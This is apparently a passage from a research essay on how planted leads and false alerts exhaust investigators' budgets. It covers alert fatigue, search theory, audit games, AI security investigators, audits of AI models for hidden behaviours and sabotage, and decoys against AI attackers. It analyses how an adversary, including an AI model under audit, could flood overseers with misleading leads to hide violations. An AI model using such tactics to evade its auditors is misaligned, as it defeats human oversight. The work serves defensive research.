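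If staff respond to a burst of false alerts by adding an exclusion, they could therefore create a blind spot that lasts for years after only an hour of disruption, so an adversary may not need to exhaust anybody. German jamming of British radar in 1942 worked similarly, except that the operators ignored the interference out of habit instead of changing a rule.

Exclusions are still sensible when they are narrow and depend on something an intruder can't easily control. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran count 18% of the file-based exclusions as clearly meeting this standard. They suggest starting reviews with the 12% that are both broad and easy for an intruder to meet. If each exclusion had an expiry date, it would also come up for review without an alert.

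### From accidental to deliberate noise

High dismissal rates are the most common evidence of alert fatigue, but they don't show that reviewers are making mistakes. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) reports that clinicians override more than 90% of drug-interaction alerts. Ancker and colleagues point out that overrides are often justified. In the example with 98 honest leads, a reviewer who dismissed all 98 without looking would be right 91% of the time and would miss every violation that triage had passed on.

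Dismissing leads quickly can even help reviewers find more violations with the same effort. Suppose the overseer's staff have 200 leads, 102 of them planted, and skim them all at half the usual effort instead of investigating 100 fully. If skimming catches a share s of the real violations, they will find 9 × s on average, compared with 4.5 from full investigations, so skimming is better whenever s is more than half.

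An adversary who wants reviewers both to stop paying attention and to waste time needs different leads for each. Many similar false alerts encourage reviewers to dismiss the whole group, but they take up little time after that, and they help only if the real attack resembles them. Varied, plausible leads take longer to dismiss and don't require the real attack to resemble them, but each one needs more preparation.

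Studies of accidental alarms could underestimate the harm from planted ones, because an adversary would adapt to the staff and ordinary noise does not. They could also overestimate it, because staff may treat a sudden flood of alarms as a sign of an attack. The operator in Huang and Zhu's model never does this.

There is little public evidence that attackers deliberately exhaust analysts, apart from the claims of companies that sell security products. Huang and Zhu cite a security blog post to support the idea. They also cite tools that generate false alerts, but the developers tested these on Snort, a detection program, and not on the people who read its output. Alahmadi and colleagues mention no feints in their account of the Target theft.

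Researchers could test the effect of feints directly by giving two groups of analysts the same real attacks, adding feints to one group's alerts, and comparing how many attacks each group found. The feints would have to adapt to the analysts' actions, since a fixed set would only reproduce ordinary false alarms. The experiment could build on the *Cry Wolf* platform.

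## How AI investigators handle planted leads

Controlled tests of this kind are much easier to run on AI investigators, because researchers can give the same agent the same case many times, with and without misleading information. Researchers can use these tests to examine the argument that AI will solve the problem of planted leads because an AI investigator does not get tired and is cheap enough for an overseer to have it check every lead.

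For this argument to hold, AI investigators need stamina and cheap computing, but they must also judge correctly which leads are false and leave people with little to check.

### Machines do not tire

AI investigators avoid much of the fatigue that affects people. When Tsegai and colleagues tested agents on their 1,247 alerts, each investigation started afresh from a single alert, so an agent could not get used to false alarms or lose concentration towards the end of a shift.

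The agents still gave up too easily within a case. Tsegai and colleagues compared five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Each agent searched the logs around an alert, then closed the alert or escalated it to a person. When none of the searches returned any records, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the alerts that came from a real attack. One design closed 99% of them, compared with 30% of real-attack alerts when at least one search found something. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. But because most alerts are innocent, closing them after empty searches was right 937 times and wrong 211 times across the five designs. The habit could therefore look harmless on average.

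Machines also lack the boredom that makes people abandon a fruitless task. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested AI agents that look for security weaknesses on networks containing honeypots, which are decoy services set up for intruders to find. One of the agents, PentestGPT, faced honeypots 1,008 times. In 511 cases it got stuck trying to communicate with the decoy and never reached a verdict, and in another 115 it reported findings about a service it had never contacted. Some of these failures probably came from tools that did not suit the industrial equipment the decoys imitated. Still, an agent that doesn't get bored needs an overseer to limit how long it spends on each lead, so the overseer again has to divide a budget of time among leads.

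### What cheap checking leaves for people

Using more computing on each alert did not make the five designs more accurate. The best design made at most three searches per alert and missed 40% of the attack alerts. The most computing-intensive design used more than six times as much computing, partly to check its own conclusions, and missed 70%.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a better system, AIDA, in which several agents play different roles. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and cost about 11 cents per alert. It also wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 innocent alerts, or about 1.2%. That rate is low, but attacks made up 18% of the alerts in this test and are far rarer in practice, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the alerts AIDA escalates. At the busy centre mentioned earlier, which gets 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, AIDA would cost roughly $2,600 to $14,600 a day.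 If it made mistakes at the same rate, it would also pass about 280 to 1,570 false alarms a day to people. Checking even 280 of them, at 10 to 20 minutes each, would take 47 to 94 hours of staff time a day.

The same arithmetic shows how large a flood has to be to exhaust the staff. If people can review H cases a day and the AI investigator wrongly escalates a share f of innocent leads, an adversary needs about

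H / f

planted leads a day to use up all their time. When f is 1.2%, that is about 85 planted leads for each human review, so AI makes flooding much harder work. But the 1.2% comes from ordinary innocent alerts. If the adversary's leads were confusing enough that the AI investigator escalated half of them, two would be enough to use up one review.

People also need to be able to check an AI investigator's report. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested agents on simulated intrusions reconstructed from reports of real ones. Each case began with three unverified leads, one from the attack and two from innocent background activity, and the agent had to cite the log records behind every claim in its report. Across 11 models, agents gathered enough evidence for 44.3% of the attacker's actions that the logs could prove, but cited enough for only 25.0%. An overseer working from the citations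 could confirm only a quarter of those actions, and would have to repeat part of the investigation to confirm more.

Some models are considerably better at gathering evidence. With complete logs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found enough evidence for 80.3% of the provable actions, compared with 16.4% from just looking up the three leads. These scores measure how much of the attack the agents documented, not how much effort they spent on the two innocent leads.

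The logs an agent can see also seem to affect which actions it documents. Wang and colleagues gave the models the same cases again without the network logs. Among actions that could be proved with or without those logs, the share with sufficient citations fell only slightly, from 27.5% to 25.9%. But 35.5% of the actions documented in the first reports no longer had sufficient citations in the second, and were largely replaced by other actions. Chance must account for some of this difference, since two runs on identical logs would also differ.

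### When the tools disagree

An AI investigator often works from the verdicts of other programs instead of the raw data. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) tested what happens when some of those verdicts are wrong. Four detectors examined records of network traffic, and most could label each record as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack. A language model then read the four results and either gave a verdict or passed the case to a person. Zhang made one, two or three of the detectors report the same wrong answer, and counted every case passed to a person as an error.

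| Detectors giving the wrong answer | Qwen 7B alone | Llama 8B alone | Qwen 7B with verification | Fixed rule with verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 of 4 | 64–72% | 50–54% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 of 4 | 29–34% | 16–21% | 91–92% | 100% |
| 3 of 4 | 7–8% | 0% | 87–88% | 80–83% |

The ranges cover both a situation in which the same detectors stayed wrong throughout and one in which the errors moved from detector to detector.

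With one bad detector, the unaided models adopted its answer in no more than 2% of cases. They mostly passed the case to a person, even when the other three detectors agreed. In a separate test, Zhang raised the bad detector's stated confidence from 50% to 99%. Qwen then declined to decide in 13% of cases, up from 1%, but was no more likely to accept the wrong answer. Zhang writes that a confidently wrong tool "paralyses rather than persuades". An adversary could therefore use up reviewers' time without persuading the model.

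An AI investigator may pass easy cases to people even when no detector is corrupted. On 300 records where uncorrupted detectors happened to disagree, Llama passed 63% to a person, although a vote weighted by each detector's past accuracy was right at least 99% of the time. Zhang estimates that such an investigator would pass on about 2,400 easy cases a day, but that appears to be the total number of disagreements. At 63%, the number would be about 1,500.

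Zhang's remedy uses evidence that the detectors cannot influence. The method gives the detectors equal votes and ignores their reported confidence. It also compares the raw measurements with labelled examples of known traffic to see which kind they most resemble. If the detectors disagree enough, or the comparison contradicts the vote, the case goes to a language model along with the result of the comparison. A fixed rule can replace the model. It chooses whichever of the two leading answers the comparison supports, and passes the case to a person if the comparison supports neither. The rule did at least as well as the language model unless three of the four detectors were wrong.

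The comparison was right every time in the main test, but an investigator can't usually expect an independent check to be that accurate. When Zhang mislabelled between 5% and 30% of the known examples, the comparison's accuracy fell to between 90% and 59%. The method repeated the comparison's errors, sometimes overruling four correct detectors. The overseer therefore has to protect the independent check and measure its accuracy.

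Verification also took more work when the detectors were under attack. The method consulted the language model on 0.7% of records when all four detectors were sound, 54% when one was wrong, and 100% when two or more were wrong. An overseer who bases the computing budget on normal traffic could exhaust it during an attack.

Zhang's experiment is only partly relevant to planted leads. Only a sixth of the records were innocent traffic that the bad detectors reported as an attack. The rest were attacks reported as innocent, which is concealment, though the resulting confusion used up human time in the same way. The errors did not change in response to the investigator. The language models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may weigh conflicting evidence better.

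These models can misread evidence, so giving them more of it does not always help. With an earlier version of the method, they adopted the wrong answer in 307 of the cases they had to resolve. The comparison had pointed to the right answer in all 307, but 88% of the models' explanations cited it as support for the wrong one. The fixed rule used the same comparison and never made this mistake.

### A second opinion from a separate agent

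Asking an agent to review its own work led to more wrong decisions in the test by Tsegai and colleagues. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and turned 132 wrong. When reviewing, the agents often reinterpreted evidence they already had instead of looking for more.

AIDA separates the reviewers from the agent that did the work, which resembles debate between AI systems. One agent, the Strategist, gathers evidence and commits to a conclusion. The Adversary looks for contradictions and gaps in the conclusion and evidence, without seeing the Strategist's private reasoning. The Judge then decides the case or asks for specific further evidence. It needs stronger grounds to close an alert than to escalate it.

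The Judge overturned the Strategist's conclusion on 31 of the 1,247 alerts, all of them innocent alerts that the Strategist would have escalated. Such mistakes waste reviewers' time, so catching them should help against planted leads. To find out which agents mattered, Tsegai and colleagues removed some of them in a test on 300 of the alerts, 54 of which came from attacks. The counts in this table follow from the rates they report.

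| Agents used | Attack alerts caught, out of 54 | False alarms, out of 246 innocent alerts | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system. It also caught a much larger share than the best ordinary design, which caught 60% when tested on all 1,247 alerts, so most of the improvement seems to come from how the Strategist gathers evidence. Review mainly reduced false alarms, and the full system used more than five times as much computing as the Strategist alone. Removing the Judge made the full system significantly worse, but the test was too small to show whether the Adversary helped. The choice of model also mattered a lot, since AIDA did as well with one small open model as with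 GPT-4.1 but caught only 5 of the 54 attacks with another of similar size.

Reviewers who rely on the same flawed evidence can all make the same mistake. In a test on alerts from a different network, the Strategist searched for activity related to a real attack and found only the original alert, and all three agents wrongly agreed to close it. A planted record could likewise mislead all three, but these tests included none, and their false alarms came from ordinary innocent activity.

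### Audits of AI models

AuditBench provides better evidence of displacement, because its investigator has a fixed budget and the researchers know the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as the investigator and ran it 16 times on each of the 56 models with each set of tools. Using ordinary conversation alone, the investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

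One extra tool, honesty steering, changes the target model's internal processing and is meant to make its answers more honest. With this tool, the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. Steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed up those confessions instead of pursuing more productive questions. The tool may also have lowered the success rate in other ways, since the experiment did not vary the number of false confessions while keeping everything else the same.

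Summaries from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, had a more mixed effect. Petri's standard scenarios focus on high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, which had little to do with most of the hidden behaviours. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as usual, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself. They identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without the summaries, but a habit of withholding information to protect animals in only 37, down from 60. Their overall success rate was 30.9%.

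The animal-welfare result is one of the clearest published cases of displacement. The investigator usually found this behaviour when it chose its own questions, but missed it much more often when someone else's findings shaped its agenda. This tendency to follow leads helps when the leads are good. The most successful tool, which used another model to write varied prompts for the target, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

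Anthropic has also tested the audits it runs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts, with scores and a summary report. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs and classified all five correctly.

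On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of results, many of which showed other kinds of bad behaviour. Bowman found the missing evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This works only if real sabotage ranks near the top, so filling the top of the list with other alarming behaviour would make sabotage harder to find.

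Bowman also did not rule out either of the harmless models, though he thought each was less than 50% likely to be a saboteur. One had given a clearly false report when asked to monitor another system, which staff would have followed up in a real audit. Both were experimental models that misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. If they had behaved as well as the released models, the automated scores alone would have identified all three saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, and a more careful saboteur would probably have been harder to find among the ordinary misbehaviour.

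Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* that deception can also lead current audit methods to confident wrong answers. Neither AuditBench nor Anthropic's blind test addressed whether an AI model would plant leads to exhaust its auditors. The false confessions in AuditBench came from an auditing tool, and the saboteurs in the blind test were not trained to distract anyone.

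### Decoys for AI attackers

Companies that protect computer networks, by contrast, want AI agents to waste effort on decoys. Some decoys contain hidden instructions, which makes them a form of hijacking. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) note in *Say Shibboleth* that AI agents are getting better at rejecting these decoys. Decoys without instructions are closer to planted leads, because they work only if the agent finds them interesting.

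An AI attacker may ignore planted leads if a better one is within reach. In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small language model attacked a mock collection of records that had a real weakness. In both runs with decoys placed nearby, the model ignored them and got the records in six steps. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model. It got the records in all 20 sessions where the weakness remained, and in none of the 20 where Ghifiardi had fixed it. In the other 20, replacing the weakness with a decoy protected the records no better than fixing it, but exposed the attacker in 19 sessions. In another trial, an AI agent with legitimate access followed a decoy and was cut off. These trials used very small models and a single target.

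Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested two more capable attackers on web applications with known flaws: Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, a program that criminals and spies had already used in real intrusions. The defence combined decoys with a system that moved any attacker it detected to an isolated copy of the application. Opus broke into 26 of 40 applications without this defence and 5 with it. ARTEX went from 20 to none, although only 31 of its 40 defended runs were valid. These figures are weak evidence about distraction, because many of ARTEX's attacks still worked on the copy. ARTEX was also detected slightly more often by attacking a weak point that the defenders had predicted than by touching a decoy.

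The attackers' reports are better evidence of how well they judged the decoys. In 110 valid runs with decoys, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine 30 times. In 20 of these runs it had no working attack, so an operator who trusted the report would have had only a decoy. Opus never reported a planted secret in 80 runs. Both attackers were warned about conveniently placed shortcuts, but Opus was also told to note any decoys it saw. The two used different models and software as well, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

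In five of the 30 reports, ARTEX labelled one item a decoy but presented another planted item as genuine. In one of these, it worked out that a password was fake but trusted something else from the same file. Roh and colleagues connect this with a questionnaire study by Prinos and colleagues, in which AI agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. The CIA's officers also kept working with Zhomov while they doubted him, but they had a better reason to.

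Better instructions can make agents much better at recognizing honeypots. Cordeiro and colleagues tested two versions of their agent, Rouxii, and gave the second instructions that explained the known signs of common honeypots and how to classify a service from them. Across three models, Rouxii correctly identified 19% of honeypots without the explanations and 97% with them. It mistook a real service for a honeypot in only 0.7% of cases. The signs appeared in the evidence almost equally often for both versions, so the agent without the explanations usually had the evidence it needed but failed to interpret it correctly.

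### From attackers to investigators

AI attackers and AI investigators can run on the same language models, and both read search results and decide what to do next. A model that misunderstands evidence in one job is therefore likely to misunderstand it in the other. Lessons about how attackers spend effort are harder to apply to investigators. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an AI attacker may spend much of a limited budget on decoys but can also reconsider whether a suspicious target is worth more effort. An attacker loses little by abandoning a doubtful target because it needs only one way in, but an investigator that abandons a doubtful lead may miss a real violation.

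Attackers also learn quickly when they are wrong, because a fake password does not work, whereas an investigator may never find out whether a closed lead was real. For both reasons, planted leads could distract AI investigators more than decoys distract AI attackers. However, a company defending its own network can control nearly everything an intruder sees, while an audited party often controls only part of what an investigator sees. That would make convincing planted leads harder to create than convincing decoys.

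Human attackers have had trouble with decoys too. The Tularosa study tested 130 professional security testers, varying whether decoys were present and whether the testers knew there might be any. Cordeiro and colleagues report that people who had been told about possible deception made less progress and spent more effort, even when they could not reliably identify the decoys. Rouxii's instructions were much more specific, so the two experiments do not show that machines cope better than people. But they suggest that an overseer should explain what particular kinds of planted lead look like. A general warning that some leads may be false could slow the investigation without helping anyone recognise them.

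The earlier example of screening 200 leads, 102 of them planted, shows how much such knowledge could help. An investigator who recognised 97% of the planted leads and discarded 0.7% of the honest ones would find 7.1 violations on average. One who recognised only 19% would find 4.0 even if they discarded no honest leads, which is fewer than the 4.5 found without any screening.

However, Rouxii's 97% is probably too optimistic for planted leads. Its instructions drew on years of published research into widely used honeypot software, so the signs of a honeypot were already well known. No such research exists for a lead that an adversary invents for one investigation.

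## Dividing an inspection budget against an opponent who can plant leads

An overseer who can't tell planted leads from honest ones can still choose how to divide the budget. In the original example, the overseer could investigate 100 leads and had only 98, so the chance of finding any given violation was 0.90, because triage had dropped one in ten violations. If an adversary adds 100 planted leads that also pass triage, the overseer can investigate only 100 of the 198 leads, and the chance falls to 0.90 × 100 / 198, or about 0.45.

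In general, the chance of finding a violation is

P = d × min(1, B / (N + M))

where d is the share of violations that triage passes on and, as before, B is the number of investigations, N the number of honest leads and M the number of planted ones. If each planted lead takes k times as much effort as an honest one, k × M replaces M. With 100 planted leads that each take three times the usual effort, the chance is only 0.23.

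The first two planted leads do nothing here, because the overseer had two investigations to spare. After that, each one does less harm than the one before. The 102 planted leads in the earlier example halved the overseer's chance, but halving it again takes another 200, and a third halving takes another 400. If triage flagged half as many innocent events, the overseer's chance with 100 planted leads would rise from 0.45 to 0.59.

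The formula assumes that all leads look alike and that the overseer picks among them at random. Researchers have studied more complex versions of the problem since the 1960s, at first mainly for military use.

### Searching among false contacts

Danskin's *A Theory of Reconnaissance* (1962) asked how to divide reconnaissance flights among regions that contain both real targets and decoys. Under Danskin's assumptions, each additional flight over a region at first yields more information than the one before it, and later yields less. Spreading flights thinly over every region can therefore yield less information than searching a few regions thoroughly.

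The side under observation does nothing in that version. In the second part of Danskin's paper, it has a fixed budget for confusing the observer and must also maintain a minimum real threat. Danskin solved one special case and proved that in general the game has a solution in which the players choose at random among several plans. This was an early model of an opponent who deliberately wastes a searcher's effort, but most later work on false contacts again assumed a passive opponent.

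Dobbie's 1974 report for the US Navy, *Search Procedures in the Presence of False Contacts*, calls a 1971 paper by Stone and Stanshine the first serious attempt at a theory of search with false targets. In their theory, false contacts come from real objects such as wrecks. The searcher investigates each contact until it is identified, then marks it so that nobody checks it again. Stone and Stanshine fixed the search plan in advance and did not adjust it for the number of false targets found. But Dobbie's *Some Search Problems with False Contacts* (1973) showed that the best plan generally depends on that number.

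Finding one planted lead can raise the number an overseer expects to remain. This would not happen in a search for shipwrecks in a bay known to hold exactly five, where finding one leaves four. Nor would it happen if wrecks were scattered independently at a known average density, because their number would follow a Poisson distribution and finding one would reveal nothing about how many are left. But suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that an adversary has planted 100 leads, and that otherwise there are none. The expected number is 50. If the overseer then finds one lead that is clearly planted, the expected number remaining rises to 99. An overseer should therefore revise the plan as results arrive. *Optimal semi-adaptive search with false targets* reports simulations in which revising estimates during a search raised the chance of finding the target by up to 12%.

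Dobbie's report lists decoys among the causes of false contacts, including clouds of bubbles that a submarine produces by releasing chemicals. It describes four versions of a search for a moving target. Dobbie fully solved two and found a method for a third. In the unsolved version, the target generates the false contacts and moves without regard to the searcher. Even in this version, the false contacts arrive at a constant rate that the searcher knows, so the target isn't choosing them to waste the searcher's time.

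Kress, Lin and Szechtman (2008), in *Optimal discrete search with imperfect specificity*, found a simple rule for a target hidden in one of several areas. A sensor scans one area at a time, and a team checks every detection. To find the target as fast as possible, the searcher should always scan the area with the highest value of

p × π / (c + q × C)

where π is the current probability that the target is there, p is the chance that the sensor detects a target that is present, c is the time a scan takes, q is the chance of a false detection and C is the time the team needs to rule one out. The top of the fraction is the chance of a real find, and the bottom is the time the scan can be expected to use up if the target is elsewhere.

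Suppose a violation is in one of two departments, with probability 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. A scan takes an hour and detects the violation 90% of the time, and ruling out a false detection takes 20 hours. If 5% of scans produce a false detection in either department, the scores (chance of finding the violation per expected hour) are 0.27 and 0.18, so the overseer starts with the first. If planted evidence raises the first department's false detection rate to 15%, its score falls to about 0.14 and the overseer starts with the second.

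Kress and colleagues assume that the error rates are properties of the sensor, and the rule is correct if they are. But if a violator planted the evidence to drive the overseer away, the first department becomes more suspect. The overseer should return to it if the planted evidence raises the probability of a violation there from 0.60 to more than 0.67. The overseer can make this small revision only by asking why the false detections have increased.

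### When to give up on a lead

Some false contacts can never be ruled out. If the noise comes from the sonar set itself, there is no object to identify, and the searcher can keep looking for the source indefinitely. Iida, Hohzaki and Kaiho (1997), in *Optimal Investigating Search Maximizing the Detection Probability*, worked out when to stop. The longer an investigation goes on without confirming a contact, the less likely the contact is to be real, so the searcher should stop when another hour on it is no more likely to find the target than an hour of wider search.

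In one example, half of the contacts are real. If confirming a real contact takes a day on average, finding a new contact takes about five days. With plenty of time left, the searcher should give up on a contact after about 2.6 days, when the chance that it is real has fallen from 50% to 7%. With less than about 3.9 days left, the searcher should stay with the contact to the end, because a new one is unlikely to turn up in time. For the same reason, it can be best to ignore weak contacts early in a search and pursue them near the end.

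Iida and colleagues also showed that the searcher should give up sooner when contacts of the same quality become more frequent. Planting contacts makes them more frequent but lowers their average quality. If an adversary doubles the number of contacts in the example, so that one turns up every 2.5 days and only a quarter are real, the same method gives a limit of about 1.8 days.

| Contacts | Days allowed per contact | Average days needed to find the target |
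|---|---|---|
| None planted | 2.6 | 14.6 |
| Half planted | 2.6 | 20.2 |
| Half planted | 1.8 | 19.4 |
| Half planted | 10 | 41 |

Adjusting the limit recovers little of the loss caused by planted contacts, but having a reasonable limit matters a great deal, as it does with an absorbing lead. In the earlier example, one lead that took as much effort as 50 ordinary investigations cut the violations found from 9 to about 4.6. If the overseer had abandoned that lead after the effort of five ordinary investigations, 95 investigations would have remained for the 98 honest leads, enough to find 8.7 violations on average.

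A limit also makes the overseer abandon real cases that need more work than it allows. In the theory, an investigation either confirms the contact or reveals nothing, but an adversary can supply something new whenever interest fades. Zhomov kept the CIA's attention for three years partly by promising to reveal his best information later. The overseer should therefore count all effort since the lead arrived toward the limit, instead of starting again from zero after each promise.

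### An opponent who makes the fakes

Lin and Washburn (2010) point out in *The Effect of Decoys in IED Warfare* that search theory treats false positives as random noise, not as objects an opponent has placed to mislead. They studied insurgents who put real and fake bombs on a road. A fake does no damage, but it delays the patrol that clears it. If x fakes appear per day and each takes t days of a patrol's time, clearing them occupies an average of x × t patrols. Once that equals the number of patrols available, fakes pile up and the patrols no longer remove any real bombs.

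The insurgents have a fixed budget, so each fake leaves less for real bombs. When a fake cost a quarter as much as a real bomb, the insurgents did best by spending half the budget on fakes, which overwhelmed the patrols and raised the damage by about a quarter compared with using no fakes. When a fake cost a third as much, they did best with none. A moderate number was never best, so Lin and Washburn warn that an opponent is likely to use either no fakes or a great many. Their inputs are illustrative, and they note that nobody had yet seen fakes used systematically for this purpose in Iraq or Afghanistan.

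Planted leads had diminishing returns in the 1,000-event example, but with these fakes, each additional one did more harm as their number approached the saturation point. This is because unchecked leads in the example lapse at the end of each period, while a fake stays on the road until a patrol deals with it. A regulator with a legal duty to investigate every complaint is in the same position as the patrols. It may see little effect from a growing number of planted complaints until they take up nearly all its capacity.

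The damage also depends on what the opponent knows. When Lin and Washburn added a second, identical road, the best plan was to divide the patrols evenly between the two. Insurgents who knew this could raise total damage by half by concentrating on one road instead of splitting their effort. The patrols would presumably react, and Lin and Washburn expected the side with better information to have the advantage.

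### Audits that the opponent can predict only in part

An overseer can make such knowledge less useful by choosing at random what to inspect. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) describes a defender, such as a hospital, that can audit only one of several targets. The hospital commits to a probability of auditing each target. An employee, who may know these probabilities but not which target the hospital will draw, then violates the rules at whichever target is most profitable. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

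Suppose there are two sets of records, worth 3 and 1 to an employee who gets away with reading them. If the hospital always audits the more valuable set, the employee reads the other and gains 1. If the hospital audits the more valuable set three times in four and the other set one time in four, the employee expects to gain 0.75 from either. If the hospital also fines anyone it catches 1, it does best to audit the more valuable set two times in three and the other set one time in three, and the expected gain falls to 0.33. Blocki and colleagues include fines of this kind, but they also count the harm that heavy punishment does to the hospital, such as a fearful workplace.

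Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, report that Los Angeles police adopted a system based on Stackelberg games to randomise road checkpoints at the city's international airport, and that US air marshals adopted another to choose international flights.

An audit game has a fixed list of targets and no false alerts, so the employee cannot distract the hospital. But many organisations use alerts to choose what to audit, and Yan, Li and colleagues adapted the audit game to that problem.

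### Games about alerts

Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee open patients' records about 1.8 million times on a working day, which sets off more than 30,000 alerts. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses this data to design an audit policy. The auditor groups alerts by type, such as a nurse opening a colleague's medical record, draws an order of the types at random, and works through them in that order, with a cap on the effort spent on each type. A violator's chance of being caught is the average share of alerts of that type that the auditor checks. Policies designed this way did better than simpler ones, though they are approximate because computing the exact best policy takes too long.

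Yan and colleagues take the number of innocent alerts from past records. They put the chance that an adversary could successfully manipulate that number at "almost zero", because the effort would outweigh the benefit of a few undetected violations. This is plausible in a hospital, where an alert identifies the employee and anyone who opened a hundred strange records would attract attention, but much less so where anyone can submit a lead anonymously or software can generate leads in bulk.

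In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) assume a stronger attacker, who sees all the current alerts and knows the defender's policy. They tested several policies with Suricata, a free intrusion detector that gives each type of alert a fixed priority. The test network was small, so they multiplied its false alerts by 100 to imitate a larger one. Top-priority alerts then averaged 48,100 per half hour, while the defender could investigate only 500 to 1,500 alerts in total. A defender who followed the priorities would never have reached the other types, so an attacker could escape investigation by choosing attacks that raised no top-priority alerts. Dividing the investigations evenly among the seven types worked much better, and a policy that learned by playing against simulated attackers did 50% better than the even division.

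The attacker in this game also has a limited budget, and the learned policy lost only about 5% of its effectiveness when the defender misjudged that budget. But the budget covers attacks, not planted alerts, and the innocent alerts still follow a pattern that both sides know. Tong and colleagues mention that in an earlier model by Schlenker and colleagues, both sides knew even the exact number of innocent alerts.

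The attacker can add alerts only by launching real attacks, which those alerts may expose. The published numbers suggest that a feint could still work. One damaging attack raised six alerts of a type that innocent activity raised about 1,600 times per half hour. A defender who checks 143 alerts of that type, an even share of 1,000 investigations, has a 43% chance of checking at least one of the six. A less damaging attack raised 862 alerts of the same type, and the attacker had the resources to launch both. Doing so would cut the defender's chance of checking one of the six to 30%, but the defender would almost certainly discover the lesser attack.

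### What changes when the alerts are planted

| Model | Where false leads come from | Can the opponent add more? |
|---|---|---|
| Danskin, first part | Decoys already in place | No |
| Danskin, second part | The side under observation | Yes, on a fixed budget |
| Dobbie | Real objects such as wrecks | No |
| Iida and colleagues | Noise at a known rate | No |
| Kress and colleagues | Sensor errors at known rates | No |
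| Lin and Washburn | The opponent | Yes, on a fixed budget |
| Blocki and colleagues | There are none | No |
| Yan, Li and colleagues | Routine work | No |
| Tong and colleagues | Routine activity | Only by launching real attacks |

Most of these models therefore take false leads as given. (Huang and Zhu's RADAMS, which lets an attacker launch feints, is another exception.) An overseer who uses these models has to estimate the number of false leads from past logs. Tong and colleagues suggest statistical methods that resist tampering with the logs, but these methods protect only past records, so they don't help with a later flood of false leads.

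The overseer must also guess whether a sudden flood of type A leads is meant to bury a type A violation or to draw attention away from a type B violation. Violators can exploit type B if the overseer always responds by inspecting type A, and they can hide type A violations in the flood if the overseer always ignores it. As in the audit game, the overseer's best guarantee against an opponent who knows the policy comes from making violations of both types equally risky.

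### Capping each type of lead

Capping the number of investigations for each type of lead protects part of the budget when an adversary floods one type. Suppose the 98 honest leads divide evenly between types A and B, and the overseer allows at most 50 investigations of each type. If an adversary plants 100 leads of type A, the overseer can investigate only 50 of the 149 type A leads but can still investigate all 49 type B leads.

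| Policy | Chance of finding a violation in A | Chance of finding a violation in B | Violations found, if five are in each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common pool | 0.45 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Cap of 50 for each type | 0.30 | 0.90 | 6.0 |

The caps let the overseer find more violations in total, but they also help an adversary who wants to hide a particular violation of type A, because they lower its chance of discovery from 0.45 to 0.30. An adversary who can choose between the two types will choose A, whereas under the common pool both types carry the same risk of discovery. Caps are therefore a good policy if most violations have nothing to do with the person planting the leads, but a poor one if the planter's own violation matters most.

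The overseer can avoid this choice by sorting leads by who could have influenced them as well as by subject. Type A could contain tips and reports that the audited party might have planted, and type B could contain leads from records it can't alter. When an AI model is under investigation, for example, type A might contain its explanations of its own behaviour, and type B the access logs of systems it can't write to. Caps then confine the flood to type A, and a violation that leaves a trace in type B records still has a 0.90 chance of discovery.

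Caps do nothing for violations that never produce a lead of any type, such as the one that triage dropped in the example.

### The random reserve

A random reserve can find such a violation because the draw covers all the events. If the overseer sets aside 20 of the 100 investigations and assigns them at random among the 1,000 events, every event has at least a 2% chance of investigation. The 100 planted leads halve the chance of discovery through leads, but if they come from new events, they lower this minimum only to 20 / 1,100, or 1.8%.

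A much larger flood would also dilute the lottery, and with 9,000 extra events the floor would be 0.2%. The overseer can prevent this by drawing from something the adversary can't easily multiply, such as machines, employees or hours of the day, and examining what happened there. The draw must also happen after the events, or at least stay secret until then. As in an audit game, the adversary may know the odds but not the result.

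A 2% chance of review is weak protection against a single violation. The penalty must be more than 49 times the gain to deter a violator who weighs only the gain from success against the penalty for discovery. Even this low rate requires many reviews in a large collection. Reviewers would have to draw about 2,800 of the 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic scanned in 2026 to give each one that chance.

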